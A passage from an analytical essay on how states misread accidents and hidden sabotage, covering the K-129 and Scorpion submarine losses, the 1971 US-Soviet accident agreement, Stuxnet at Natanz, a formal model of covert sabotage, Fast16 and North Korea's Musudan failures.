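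Later retellings made the case against the *Swordfish* look stronger. Rear Admiral Anatoly Shtyrov, a former deputy chief of intelligence for the Pacific Fleet, wrote in 2005 that the submarine had arrived in Japan at night on March 11 or 12 with a crumpled conning tower and left at dawn after hurried repairs. The log and the newspapers give a different date and length of stay. If the acoustic record is right, Shtyrov's dates would clear the *Swordfish*, since it could not have been in Japan and far out in the Pacific on the same night.

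In 1975 the American press reported the salvage, making it public that the United States had found a wreck the Soviet navy could not find. Rear Admiral Viktor Dygalo, who had commanded K-129's division, tried to work out how. Rule's *Why Those Concerned in Russia Still Believe* (2013) quotes his argument that the US Navy had only one underwater listening station working in the Pacific in 1968, and that it could not have registered the loss. Dygalo reasoned that if the Americans had not heard K-129 sink, they must have been present when it sank.

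### The evidence that the United States kept secret

Each of these clues had an innocent explanation, and the United States had a reason to hide every one of them.

The *Swordfish* had damaged its periscope by hitting ice. In a 1999 letter to a senator, the director of naval intelligence wrote that the submarine had struck an iceberg in the Sea of Japan on March 2, more than a week before K-129 sank. Former crew members tell a similar story. One recalled that the officer at the periscope got a black eye and that the crew packed wood under the damaged scope, fearing it would be pushed down and flood the boat. After fifty years, they disagree about whether the mission ended early and who was at the periscope.

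A chart in the briefing notes prepared for the head of the US Navy is better evidence. It places the *Swordfish* just south of Vladivostok on the day K-129 sank, some 2,000 miles from the wreck. Streifer and Sabitov regard this as proof that the submarine was elsewhere. That is a little strong, because the chart shows only where the Navy believed the *Swordfish* to be, but the Navy drew it for its own use and not for the Soviets to see.

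The *Swordfish* had been spying on the Soviet fleet. Streifer and Sabitov think the command at Yokosuka left the ice out of its statement so that the public would not connect the damage with the *Pueblo* crisis. The same secrecy affected the copy of the log that American officials gave the Russians in 1995. It covers March 1 to 17 on a single page, and the boxes for the submarine's position are blank. The position was the one fact in dispute, so the log gave a Russian official who already suspected the *Swordfish* little reason to change his mind.

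The Americans also had to keep their sensors' capabilities secret. Robarge writes that the Air Force recorders were ten times more sensitive than the displays on the Navy's listening system. Telling Moscow what the sensors could hear would have helped Soviet submarines avoid them, and before 1974 it would also have drawn attention to the wreck that the CIA hoped to raise. *Project Azorian* (Aid, Burr and Blanton, 2010) points out that even the CIA's internal history of the salvage, declassified in 2010, omits how the agency learned where K-129 lay.

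An innocent navy would have refused to discuss secret patrols just as a guilty one would, so the US Navy's refusal was very weak evidence of guilt. The US Navy also knew the position of the Soviet wreck, and how suspicious that looked depended entirely on how good the Soviets thought American sensors were. Dygalo rated them so low that he saw guilt as the only explanation. His conclusion followed logically from that false premise, and the people who could have corrected it were bound to secrecy. The one public clue came in October 1968, when the US Navy found the wreck of its own lost submarine, the *Scorpion*. Rule thinks this should have alerted Soviet officers to what American listening stations could do.

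Rule also offers two arguments that don't depend on secret data. About 130 men served on the *Swordfish*, and all of them would have had to keep silent for 45 years. And if an American submarine had sunk K-129, the United States would hardly have wanted to raise the wreck in front of hundreds of salvage workers. The evidence would surely have been safer three miles down, which counts against the possible objection that the salvage was meant to remove it.

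After the Cold War, a joint commission on missing servicemen let the Russians ask the Americans directly about the submarine's loss. Malcolm Toon, the American co-chairman, obtained a briefing from the most senior US experts and told the commission that the United States "had nothing to do with the loss of the submarine". He said the Soviet search had prompted the Americans to review sensor data, but he did not hand over the data. The Americans also gave Russia a film of the burial at sea of crew members whose bodies the CIA had recovered, and later the submarine's bell. Many Russians, including officials, still believed a collision had sunk the submarine. Toon's assurance could persuade only those who already trusted him, because a guilty government would have said the same thing.

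Clearing the *Swordfish* would not have ended the suspicion either, because it could shift to another ship. Streifer and Sabitov record a story that an American naval officer told a Soviet consulate in 1974 that his ship had hit and sunk a submarine, and that a Boston newspaper had reported it. The Library of Congress could not find the article. When the Russian submarine *Kursk* sank in August 2000, Russian officials again blamed a collision with an American submarine at first, but later acknowledged that a torpedo fuel fire had set off the weapons on board.

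### The *Scorpion* and the revenge theory

The US nuclear-powered attack submarine *Scorpion* sank on May 22, 1968, with 99 men aboard. It was returning from the Mediterranean to Norfolk, Virginia, and the Navy had diverted it to watch a group of Soviet ships near the Canary Islands. The Navy therefore had at least as much reason as Amel'ko to suspect an attack. Its court of inquiry considered that possibility first and rejected it.

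A U.S. Naval Institute article written thirty years after the *Scorpion* was lost describes the evidence. Listening stations had recorded an explosion and then the hull collapsing, but nothing that sounded like a torpedo attack. US intelligence had noticed no unusual radio traffic from the Soviet ships, which stayed in the same area. The Navy found the wreck in October about 400 miles southwest of the Azores, hundreds of miles from the Soviet ships, and none of the photographs showed a hit from outside. The Americans could clear the Soviets because they had recordings of their own submarine's last minutes, but the Soviets had no such recordings of K-129.

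The court heard 76 witnesses and met again after the wreck was found, but never determined the cause. John Craven, who headed its technical advisers, argued that one of the *Scorpion*'s own torpedoes had started up by accident and exploded. The Navy's Bureau of Weapons disputed this and commissioned a study to undermine it. Vice Admiral Arnold Schade, who commanded the Atlantic submarine fleet, suspected flooding through the trash disposal unit. A later group of structural experts favored a battery explosion.

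The Naval Institute article puts most of the blame on maintenance. After losing the submarine *Thresher* in 1963, the Navy ordered new safety systems, but it postponed much of that work on the *Scorpion*, which sailed with 109 repair orders outstanding. Schade testified that the submarine's condition was above average, and the court called it excellent. Blaming a Soviet attack would have spared the Navy embarrassing questions about maintenance, so the court's refusal to do so deserves some weight. In the survey *U.S. Navy Non-Combat Submarine Losses and Major Accidents*, Cox (2018), the director of the Navy's history office, puts the likelihood of a Soviet attack at "about zero".

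The best-known case for an attack comes from Ed Offley, an American military reporter, in newspaper articles and then in his 2007 book *Scorpion Down*. He argues that the Soviets sank the *Scorpion* in revenge for K-129, which they believed the *Swordfish* had deliberately rammed. John Walker, a US Navy warrant officer who spied for Moscow, had sold it the keys to an American encryption machine, and the North Koreans had captured machines of that type on the *Pueblo*. Offley suggests that with both, the Soviets could have read the orders sent to the *Scorpion* and waited for it. His articles also quote a retired American naval attaché, who said a Soviet vice admiral had told him of a secret agreement that neither side would press the other about its lost submarine.

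Walker's spying was real and did great damage, and the Soviets may have been able to read some of those orders, but this would show only that an ambush was possible. The timing also weakens the case for revenge. In June 1968, weeks after the *Scorpion* sank, Amel'ko, who commanded the fleet that had lost K-129, was still telling Smirnov that he did not know who had sunk it. The Soviet Navy would have had to take revenge before he knew whom to blame. The claim of a secret agreement rests on secondhand testimony and explains away the lack of documents supporting it. The retired Russian admiral Vyacheslav Popov called the whole story "purely journalistic fiction". He would presumably have denied it even if it were true, but the physical evidence supports him.

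### Why neither side escalated

Soviet leaders made no public accusation in 1968, partly because they were hiding the loss. To accuse the United States, they would have had to admit that a submarine with three nuclear missiles had vanished and that they couldn't find it. Robarge writes that the government told the families only that the men had drowned accidentally, and kept their names out of print for more than 25 years. The Soviet public could not demand revenge for a disaster it had not heard about, unlike Hearst's readers, who had known about the *Maine* within days.

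The slow pace of the investigation also helped. The Soviet Navy spent two months searching before the commission finished its work, and even then the evidence against the *Swordfish* was a newspaper report about a periscope. It also helped that Amel'ko and Shtyrov both described an accident, although some Soviet officers believed there had been a deliberate ramming. Shtyrov wrote that "the Americans are not fools; they also want to live". An accident caused by careless seamanship might call for a protest, but hardly for retaliation.

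The dangerous moment came with the salvage. In December 1974 a Soviet naval attaché told an American officer at a party near Washington, "If you go back there it would mean war." News of the salvage reached the national press the following March, and President Gerald Ford met his advisers. James Schlesinger, the secretary of defense, wanted to acknowledge the bare facts. William Colby, the director of central intelligence, disagreed. The White House record of the discussion, *Matador Meeting* (1975), shows him recalling that President Eisenhower's admission had worsened the crisis over the U-2, the spy plane that the Soviets shot down in 1960. Colby did not want to put Moscow under similar pressure to respond, and his advice prevailed.

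Secretary of State Henry Kissinger applied the same reasoning to private messages. In *Soviet Query on Submarine Salvage* (1975), he warned Ford that any written confirmation "would challenge the Soviets", who could save it for later use. He proposed telling them orally that the United States neither confirmed nor denied intelligence activities.

Moscow was also restrained, though it did post a tug over the wreck. The Soviet government had sent Kissinger a private note asking for an explanation, information about the bodies and an end to any salvage, but it had not accused the United States of sinking the submarine. A private accusation would have carried little risk, so either the leadership did not share the admirals' theory or it saw nothing to gain by raising it.

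On April 3 Kissinger assured the Soviet ambassador that the United States would carry out no operations involving Soviet submarines, according to Dobrynin (1975), in *Record of a Conversation with the Secretary of State*. In the same meeting he pressed for a date for the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev's visit to the United States, which suggests what a quarrel would have put at risk. The promise was less firm than it sounded, because Ford did not formally cancel a second salvage until June, after Kissinger explained to him in a memorandum that a Soviet vessel could disable the recovery ship by bumping into it.

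### The 1971 agreement on unexplained nuclear incidents

On September 30, 1971, between the sinkings and the salvage, the two governments signed an agreement in Washington on how to respond to some kinds of unexplained events. The State Department's *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* (1971) traces it to discussions of accidental war that ran alongside the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks but does not mention the lost submarines.

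Article 2 requires each side to notify the other immediately of an accidental or unauthorized incident, or "any other unexplained incident involving a possible detonation of a nuclear weapon", if it could create a risk of nuclear war. Article 3 requires the same when warning systems detect unidentified objects, or when there are "signs of interference with these systems or with related communications facilities". Article 4 requires each side to give advance notice of missile launches that will go beyond its own territory toward the other. Article 5 requires each side to act in other unexplained nuclear incidents so as "to reduce the possibility of its actions being misinterpreted". The two governments use their hotline for urgent messages.

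The agreement would probably have made little difference to K-129. The Soviet Navy did not know whether anything had exploded, and it could have argued that Article 2 did not apply because a missing submarine created no risk of war. Article 5 says only that a government "may" inform the other or ask it for information, so Moscow could have asked where the *Swordfish* had been and Washington could have declined to answer. No article requires a state to explain what caused an incident or to show its evidence, so the log could have stayed blank and the recordings secret. The agreement also binds only two states and does not cover sabotage of a missile factory or an enrichment plant.

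Article 3 does more about misattribution because it requires a government that finds signs of interference with its warning system to tell the state it is most likely to suspect. That state can then deny involvement or share what it knows while the first government's leaders are still deciding what to believe. Its denial might be no easier to check than Toon's was, but it would come within hours rather than 25 years later. Governments have also used the hotline for matters outside the treaty. Russia Matters' *U.S.-Russian and Multilateral Agreements to Prevent War* notes that President Barack Obama used it in October 2016 to warn Vladimir Putin against using hackers to disrupt the American election.

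## Natanz: real sabotage taken for bad engineering

Iran had no agreement of that kind with the United States or Israel, and for about two years it would not have known what to ask them. A computer worm, which outsiders later named Stuxnet, was wrecking centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. The attackers had planned for the sabotage to go unnoticed, and the plant's managers blamed their own staff. The Soviet admirals had probably made the opposite mistake, suspecting an enemy when there had only been an accident.

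### What the owners saw

The engineers at Natanz had good reason to expect breakages. Their centrifuge, the IR-1, was an aging and unreliable design that Iran had bought from the Pakistani nuclear chief Abdul Qadeer Khan. Officials close to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors visited the plant, put the normal failure rate at up to 10 percent a year, according to Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010) in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* In 2008 an official from a government closely following the program told their institute that Iran was running the machines below their design speed so that fewer would break.

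The attackers meant their sabotage to look like these ordinary losses. *Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran*, by the New York Times reporter David Sanger (2012), gives the fullest account of their plan. Sanger interviewed American, European and Israeli officials involved in the operation, all of whom insisted on anonymity. They told him that the United States and Israel had built the worm together, under a program that President George W. Bush began in 2006 and President Barack Obama continued. One of the program's architects expected the Iranians to blame "bad parts, or bad engineering, or just incompetence."

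An early version of Stuxnet was active by late 2007. It interfered with valves in six of the 18 cascades (groups of 164 linked centrifuges) in one section of the plant. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013) points out that this could have damaged many machines without destroying so many that the operators grew suspicious. A later version, released in June 2009, changed the centrifuges' speed. The worm also recorded the plant's normal readings and played them back to the control room during an attack, and no two attacks were exactly alike.

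At first the damage at Natanz looked like a bad year for equipment failures. Zetter's *An Unprecedented Look at Stuxnet, the World's First Digital Weapon* reports that the plant had 984 fewer centrifuges enriching uranium in November 2009 than in June. Between November and late January, Iran disconnected 11 of the 18 cascades in the plant's second module. Albright and his co-authors estimate from the inspectors' reports that Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges. It had 8,692 installed at the peak, so it lost in a few months about as many as it would normally lose in a year.

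Albright and his co-authors considered two other possible causes, a faulty batch of parts and Iran's first use of its own components to fill a module. They doubted both explanations because the first module was running fairly well and the bad machines should have failed sooner. They knew about the worm and had other analysts' studies of its code, but they wrote only that Stuxnet was "a reasonable explanation" and that questions remained. The engineers at Natanz had to judge the same breakages without knowing that the worm existed.

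Normal readings in the control room also misled the engineers. If the readings were accurate, the plant had run each centrifuge correctly and the fault lay in the machine or in the people who built and handled it. But the worm had falsified the readings, which could have been the best evidence for telling sabotage from a flaw. Aanonsen writes in *The technopolitics of cybersecurity* (2025) that the false data convinced the plant's management that human error had caused the damage. The Iranians fired people, and a participant in the attacks told Sanger that the failures were meant to make them "feel they were stupid, which is what happened."

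That remark deserves some caution because it comes from the side that made the plan and had reason to admire it. Aanonsen cites Sanger's reporting for the blame and the firings, as do Vićić and colleagues, so all three accounts depend on his reporting. Sanger's sources relied partly on intercepted Iranian communications, which are better evidence than boasting, but nobody has published them.

Sanger's own account shows that the Iranians suspected sabotage as well as incompetence. When a few centrifuges failed, they shut down all 164 in the group and searched every one for signs of sabotage. They had encountered sabotage before, since the CIA had for years slipped faulty parts into Iran's supply chain and had rigged imported power supplies to blow up. They were probably looking for another tampered component, and a search of the hardware could not find a fault in the software that controlled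 it.

They also came to distrust their instruments. The IAEA heard that Iran had stationed people inside the plant to radio back what they saw. A mismatch between their reports and the control room screens would have exposed the false readings. But in the version that Albright and his co-authors describe, each attack lasted less than an hour and the next came about four weeks later, so an observer would nearly always have seen the plant running as the screens showed.

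While searching for the cause of the failures, the Iranians added to the damage by removing sound centrifuges. Inspectors' cameras recorded some wreckage, but they also showed the Iranians carting away machines that had seemed to work well. An American official said, "They overreacted." From the Iranians' side, removing the machines was a sensible precaution, because they could not identify the cause.

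### How the worm came to light

An engineer in Iran came close to finding the worm a year before anyone else did. Natanz had no connection to the internet, so the attackers had first infected companies that probably worked for the plant, hoping an employee would carry the worm in on a flash drive. In July 2009 a control engineer at one of these companies, Neda Industrial Group, wrote on a public forum that all the company's computers had the same fault. He had noticed that the fault spread when he moved files by flash drive but not when he used a disc, and he suspected a virus. He and his colleagues scanned their machines and found nothing. Zetter saw no sign in the discussion that they ever solved the problem.

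The worm was discovered because a coding error by the attackers let it escape from Natanz on an engineer's computer and spread around the world. In the summer of 2010, a security firm in Belarus found the malicious files while investigating why a group of computers in Iran kept crashing. The attackers now had an unexplained failure of their own, and Vice President Joe Biden blamed Israel. "It's got to be the Israelis," he said, according to Sanger, who writes that nobody has established who introduced the error.

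Obama asked whether to shut the operation down. His advisers could not tell him how much the Iranians knew, but they had evidence that the worm was still doing damage, and he let the attacks continue. Sanger's sources say that a new version disabled nearly 1,000 centrifuges within weeks. This may be the same loss that Albright and his co-authors date to the previous winter. Their date relies on inspectors' counts, which are a better guide than officials' memories. If it is right, the worst damage came before Iran had any chance of knowing the cause.

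Iran first denied that the worm had reached its enrichment plants. On November 23, 2010, the head of its atomic energy agency, Ali Akbar Salehi, said that "Westerners" had sent a virus to Iran's nuclear sites more than a year earlier, but that Iranian vigilance had kept it from doing harm. Within days President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad admitted that software had caused problems in "a limited number of our centrifuges." The inspectors' data suggest much more damage, which Iran had obvious reasons to play down. Also in November, Iran temporarily stopped all enrichment at Natanz without explanation, perhaps to clean its computers.

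The effect of the sabotage is still disputed. The Obama administration estimated internally that it delayed Iran by 18 months to two years. Other experts doubted this, because by 2012 Iran had enough fuel for five or more weapons if it enriched the material further. Dawn's *Stuxnet rattled Iran but atom work goes on* (2011) reports that Albright's institute found Iran's stockpile of enriched uranium had kept growing. According to the Iran Times, the institute also estimated that about 1,000 centrifuges had broken in routine operation, which is about as many as the worm destroyed. In WGBH's *Obama's Secret Wars Against America's Threats* (2012), Sanger defended the operation by saying that nobody will ever know whether Iran would otherwise have gone on to build far better centrifuges. That is fair, but the same defence could be made of any sabotage, successful or not.

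### What Iran did once it knew

The investigators who analyzed the worm reached no conclusion about who had made it, but Iran correctly blamed its two declared enemies, the United States and Israel, which both had the skill and the motive. Yet Iran's response was slow. In 2011 it announced a military cyber unit, and Brigadier General Gholamreza Jalali said that the unit was ready "to fight our enemies" online. In June 2012 Sanger reported only "scant evidence" that Iran had begun to strike back.

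That changed within months. In August 2012 malicious software erased data on about 30,000 computers at Saudi Aramco, the Saudi state oil company. From about the same time until well into 2013, floods of junk traffic repeatedly blocked the websites of large American banks. Little-known groups claimed both campaigns and gave motives unrelated to Natanz. The group that claimed the bank attacks said it was protesting a video that insulted the Prophet Muhammad.

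The evidence that Iran was responsible for the bank attacks is fairly strong. In March 2016 American prosecutors charged seven Iranians with carrying them out and said that the men worked for companies acting for the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, though no court has tried them. The evidence on motive comes mainly from an April 2013 briefing paper by the US National Security Agency (NSA), later leaked by the former contractor Edward Snowden. According to the paper, intercepted communications showed that the attacks were retaliation for Western action against Iran's nuclear sector. The NSA had taken part in that action and did not release the intercepts, but the paper was for internal use, and the agency had little reason to invent a motive that reflected badly on its own side's operation.

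The link between Natanz and Aramco is weaker. The same NSA writers also attributed the Aramco attack to Iran, but compared it to a data-wiping attack on Iran's own oil industry in April 2012. Aanonsen notes that Iran used a "wiper" of this kind within two years of understanding what had happened at Natanz. The timing fits retaliation for Stuxnet, but also for the April attack or the European oil embargo, which took full effect that July. Both campaigns began soon after Sanger's article, in which American officials all but confessed. This may matter, because a government can ignore an unclaimed attack more easily than one that newspapers have explained in detail. But Iran had so many grievances at once that the dates can't show which one prompted it to act.

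If the attacks on Saudi Arabia and the banks were retaliation for Natanz, Iran chose victims with no known part in the operation. Albright and his co-authors had warned in December 2010 that countries hostile to the United States might feel justified in attacking its facilities, and might even reuse the code.

Some scholars still think Stuxnet limited escalation. Obama told aides that if the operation failed, Israel might bomb Iran and start a regional war, and the Americans had brought Israel into the work partly to dissuade it from bombing. The political scientists Jason Healey and Robert Jervis call this effect "pressure release", in which a state uses a cyberattack in place of something worse. Aanonsen is wary of such claims and argues that scholars' assumptions about what cyberattacks are good for have helped create the policies they then describe. The substitution was real in at least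 one respect, since the attackers discussed an airstrike and chose the worm instead. But it was temporary, and in June 2025 Israel bombed Iran's nuclear program and the United States joined in, with Natanz among the targets.

### A model of hidden sabotage

Vićić and colleagues, whose formula for a suspicious state's estimate of its chances appears earlier, built their model with Natanz in mind. They argue that sabotage the victim never notices can help push it to abandon a program when combined with an open threat, such as sanctions, because the sabotage makes the program look hopeless. The usual theory of coercion suggests that hidden sabotage can't have this effect, because a state has to know that someone is punishing it before it can decide to comply.

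In the model, a rival wants a state to give up a program. The program's true chance of success is b, between 0 and 1, which the state can't observe. The state sees only a signal, θ, which equals b if the rival doesn't attack and b/(γ + 1) if it does, where γ measures how much the attack lowers the signal. The attack does no physical damage and only makes the program look worse than it is.

The rival is one of two types, which differ in whether the drawbacks of an attack are small enough for it to attack. The state doesn't know which type it faces and believes with probability p that it faces the one that doesn't attack. Success is worth V to the state, and sanctions do it harm S. If it quits, it gains nothing and avoids the sanctions, so it continues as long as its estimated chance of success times V is greater than S.

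The state forms its estimate by averaging two readings of the signal. If the rival cannot attack, the signal is accurate. If it can, the true chance is (γ + 1) times higher. The estimate is therefore pθ + (1 − p)(γ + 1)θ, and the state quits when the signal falls below

θ̄ = S / (V[p + (1 − p)(γ + 1)])

Suppose V = 1, S = 0.3 and γ = 1, so that the harm from sanctions equals 30 percent of the value of success and an attack halves the signal. If attacks were impossible, the state would quit whenever its true chance of success was below 0.30. The table shows this threshold when attacks are possible. In the two columns on the right, the state also updates its suspicion after a low signal, using Bayes' rule.

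| Probability p that the rival cannot attack | Not attacked | Attacked | Not attacked (Bayes' rule) | Attacked (Bayes' rule) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.27 | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.51 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.31 |
| Close to 0 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.30 |

A program with a true chance of success of 0.35 is worth continuing, but under attack its owners see a chance of only 0.175. If they think an attack is as likely as not, their cutoff is 0.20, so they quit and the sabotage works. If they are almost certain that the rival is attacking, they double every result to correct for it, which lowers their cutoff to 0.15. They then continue, and the attacker gains nothing from the operation.

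A rival with a reputation for sabotage can't simply stop, either. Take a weaker program with a true chance of success of 0.20, which its owners would abandon in a world without sabotage. If they are almost certain that they are still under attack when they are not, they observe a chance of 0.20, take the true one to be 0.40 and continue. The rival must therefore keep attacking to get the result it would have had if nobody had invented the technique. Vićić and colleagues conclude that such a rival would do better to renounce the capability publicly, if others would believe it.

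The paper states one inequality backwards. It says the cutoff is higher when attacks are possible (θ̄) than when they are not (b̄ = S/V), or b̄ < θ̄. The formulas give the reverse, θ̄ < b̄, as in the example, where 0.20 is less than 0.30. The paper's conclusion that a rival who can't attack is worse off when others think it might is correct, but it needs the corrected inequality.

The paper's formula doesn't treat a low signal as evidence of an attack, and the cutoffs also shift if the state does. If every value of b is equally likely beforehand and p = 0.5, the state estimates its chance at 5/3 of the signal and quits below a signal of 0.18, which corresponds to a true chance of 0.36 if it is under attack. The effect is in the same direction but somewhat weaker than in the paper.

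The possibility of hidden sabotage makes success more likely for rivals who can attack and less likely for those who can't. If every value of b is equally likely and p = 0.5, then under the paper's formula 40 percent of attacked states quit, compared with 20 percent of the others. The average is 30 percent, the same as if sabotage did not exist, and with this formula it stays at 30 percent for every value of p. Under Bayes' rule, the average at p = 0.5 drops to 27 percent, so the possibility of sabotage, if anything, makes states slightly less likely to quit overall.

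The model's largest limitation for studying escalation is that the state can only continue its program or quit. It can't retaliate, accuse anyone or pay for an investigation, and since it has only one rival, it can't blame the wrong one. Greater suspicion therefore only makes the state more persistent. At Natanz, suspicion also led Iran to create a cyber unit and, probably, to attack banks.

### Does the model fit Iran?

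Vićić and colleagues think that Stuxnet helped bring about the 2015 nuclear deal, in which Iran gave up most of its enriched uranium in return for sanctions relief. Iran showed little interest in negotiating before 2007 but grew more receptive in the years after the operation began, and by late 2010 its secret talks with the Obama administration were becoming a regular back channel. Vićić and colleagues admit that nobody can know what would have happened without the worm.

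The order of events is a problem for this reading. Iran learned of the sabotage in 2010, and in the model it should then have raised its estimate of its chances and become less willing to quit. But the serious bargaining came later, from 2011 to 2015. The paper's explanation is that the talks had gained their own momentum by then. A simpler explanation within the model is that S rose because the oil embargo made sanctions much more expensive. If S rises from 0.3 to 0.5 in the example, a state that fully expects sabotage quits below 0.50 instead of 0.30. Iran's engineers could have been fully confident in themselves and still thought the deal was a good one.

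The paper also compares Stuxnet with the 2025 bombing, which did far more physical damage but, the paper argues, left Iran no more willing to bargain. The contrast is suggestive, but by 2025 Iran had spent fifteen years learning to expect sabotage, and the United States had withdrawn from the 2015 deal. Either could explain Iran's refusal to bargain.

### Fast16, and engineers who may have blamed their software

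The model leaves out physical damage, whereas Stuxnet broke real machines. Fast16, malicious software from 2005 that made simulated nuclear detonations appear to fail, is a closer match. SentinelOne's *fast16* (2026) first described it in April 2026. The security firm found that the software altered high-precision engineering calculations, but could not tell which ones. A leaked NSA file had listed it among programs the agency's operators might find on a target's computer, with the note "Nothing to see here – carry on". This suggests that the United States or an ally made it, but does not prove it. In May, Symantec's *Fast16* identified two of the targeted simulation programs and showed that the tampering began only when engineers were modeling the compression of uranium in a weapon.

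Nobody has heard from the engineers, but the sabotage software contains a clue to what they may have done. It could tamper with up to ten versions of the simulation programs, and in at least one case its makers seem to have added an older version after a newer one. Symantec's researchers suggest that the users noticed something odd and went back to an earlier release, and that the attackers then targeted that release too. If so, the engineers had suspected the simulation program and sensibly tested the idea, but the problem came back. They would then have had good reason to rule out the program and blame the design.

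Symantec's researchers think an expert might have spotted inconsistencies, because the tampering changed single values and left related ones alone. But David Albright told Zero Day that reductions of 1 to 5 percent would probably not have looked unusual. He also said that Iran's weapons program already had design problems and gaps in its scientific knowledge, so a failed simulation would not have been surprising. It is disputed whether that program was still running in 2005, since American intelligence later judged that Iran had halted it in 2003. Albright is confident that Iran was the target but does not rule out North Korea or Syria.

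### Suspicion after the secret was out

Once Stuxnet was public, Iran had reason to suspect its computers whenever something broke, and Zero Day's article suggests that the news about Fast16 will have the same effect. Vićić and colleagues see this new suspicion in how Iran reacted to later accidents. They think suspicion of sabotage also helps explain why North Korea honored its missile scientists while their missiles were failing.

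After a fire at Natanz in 2020, Iran immediately accused Israel. A decade earlier, it had responded to failures there by firing its own staff. Outsiders had become just as quick to suspect sabotage. *What's behind the wave of mysterious incidents in Iran?* (Sexton and Vatanka, 2020) described a "new wave of unclaimed acts of sabotage" that included a port fire, explosions at a Tehran clinic and incidents at several industrial sites. Some of these may well have been sabotage, but a large country with old infrastructure also has accidental fires, and grouping the incidents this way encourages readers to stop asking which were accidents.

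Natanz lost power in 2021. Zetter reports Albright's view in *Sabotage at Iranian Nuclear Plant Was Likely Meant to Permanently Damage Centrifuges* that suddenly losing both main and backup power would have destroyed some of the centrifuges, which have to slow down gradually. An Iranian parliamentary spokesman called the outage "very suspicious", and a former commander of the Revolutionary Guard asked whether enemies had infiltrated the program. This time nobody seems to have blamed incompetent engineers. Foreign Minister Mohammad Javad Zarif blamed "the Zionists" and promised to respond with more advanced centrifuges, and Iran stepped up its enrichment while talks on a new deal stalled.

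In 2020, Israel's defense minister, Benny Gantz, responded to the accusation by saying, "Not every event that happens in Iran is necessarily related to us." That would have been true whether or not Israel had started the fire. A state known for covert sabotage can say little more than this even when it is innocent, so Iran had no way to tell from his answer whether Israel was responsible.

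## Missile and rocket failures after sabotage became a known possibility

After Stuxnet, other countries besides Iran also had reason to suspect sabotage. North Korean leader Kim Jong Un reportedly ordered a hunt for spies after a run of missile failures in 2016. Russian officials hinted at American interference after losing a Mars probe, and at sabotage after a hole was found in a spacecraft. Iran had the best reason of the three to suspect an enemy, yet it ruled out sabotage four days after one of its rockets blew up in 2019.

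### North Korea's Musudan

North Korea's Musudan missile has a range of about 2,200 miles, enough to reach the American base on Guam. It descends from the R-27, a Soviet submarine missile of the 1960s. According to the think tank CSIS, North Korea issued it to operational units in the early 2000s without testing it. North Korea launched eight in 2016, starting in April, and seven failed.

That autumn North Korea Intellectuals Solidarity, a group of defectors in Seoul, announced that Kim suspected American and South Korean spies. IBTimes UK's *North Korea's Kim Jong-un orders probe into two recent missile launch failures*, citing South Korea's Yonhap news agency, reports that the minister of state security headed a 60-member investigation team, according to the group's director. The director also said that the officials and workers behind the launches could no longer travel, that investigators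 had taken their phones to check their conversations, and that suspicion centered on imported parts.

All of this came from one group, and NK News' *Kim Jong Un to investigate espionage linked to failed missile launch* adds that the group cited one unnamed source. Exact numbers make the story more vivid but not more reliable, and defectors may have reasons to portray Kim as paranoid. The claim also sounded firmer as it spread. In March 2017 the New York Times wrote that Kim "was widely reported" to have ordered the inquiry, and mentioned in the same sentence that he had just executed senior security officials. A reader could easily connect the two, but the newspaper gave no evidence that the executions were related to missiles.

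More significantly, that Times article, reprinted as *Trump inherits a secret cyberwar against North Korean missile program* (Anchorage Daily News, 2017), reported that President Obama had ordered the Pentagon in early 2014 to step up cyber and electronic strikes on North Korea's missile tests, hoping to wreck them in their opening seconds. The Bush administration had earlier slipped defective parts into the missiles' supply chain. If Kim suspected American sabotage, he was right that the Americans were attempting it.

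The Times reported in April, in an article that also ran in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser as *Hand of U.S. leaves N. Korea's missile program shaken*, that even the U.S. agencies running the sabotage operation found it "nearly impossible" to tell whether it had caused a given launch to fail. One difficulty is that failed missiles tend to explode and fall into the sea in fragments.

The Times still attributed some of the failures to sabotage. It put the usual failure rate in developmental flights at 5 to 10 percent, and noted that North Korea had been a reliable missile maker for decades, so its record was getting worse when experience should have improved it. But this compares old missiles with a new one. NTI's *Reliability of Old vs New Missiles*, a chart of tests since Kim took power in 2011, shows that the older designs worked very reliably and the newer ones much less so. The missile analyst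 Jeffrey Lewis, quoted in Task & Purpose's *Is The Pentagon Really Sabotaging North Korea’s Missile Tests With Cyber Attacks?*, counted about three-quarters of all launches since 2014 as successes. The Times's most striking figure, a failure rate of 88 percent, covered only the Musudan, which failed seven times out of eight. None of this excludes sabotage, since a saboteur would also have targeted the new missile.

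John Schilling, a specialist in North Korean missiles, made the fullest case that ordinary engineering problems caused the Musudan failures. In 38 North's *Three (or Four) Strikes for the Musudan?*, written after the spring 2016 failures and well before the Times exposed the American sabotage program, he predicted that more launches would fail. The North Koreans had stretched the fuel tanks by two or three meters to gain range, and any surviving Soviet parts were at least 40 years old. Finding out why a rocket failed and fixing it takes at least several months. North Korea used to wait that long, but in April 2016 it tried again within two weeks, probably under pressure from Kim.

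Schilling's prediction deserves more weight than an explanation offered afterward. It also means the seven failures may prove less than their number suggests, because several of the Musudans may have failed from the same uncorrected fault. In the earlier example of a missile that fails three tests, each test counted as independent evidence.

In 38 North's *How to Hack and Not Hack a Missile* (2017), Schilling argued that an attacker would do better to corrupt the computer-controlled machines that mill and heat-treat a missile's parts, or the computers that analyze test results, than to hack the missile itself. A missile in flight has no connection to the outside world, and North Korea's 1960s-style missiles contain little software. Bad parts would mostly fail on the ground, and outsiders would never hear of it. The attacker would want any failure in flight to happen far downrange, because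 an explosion in front of the engineers' cameras would give them too many clues. At least two Musudans blew up on the pad or soon after liftoff, but America's Titan missile also destroyed its launch pad on its first two tests, without sabotage. By Schilling's criteria, a better candidate for sabotage than the Musudan was the KN-08, which appeared as a mock-up in 2012 and passed no ground test until 2016.

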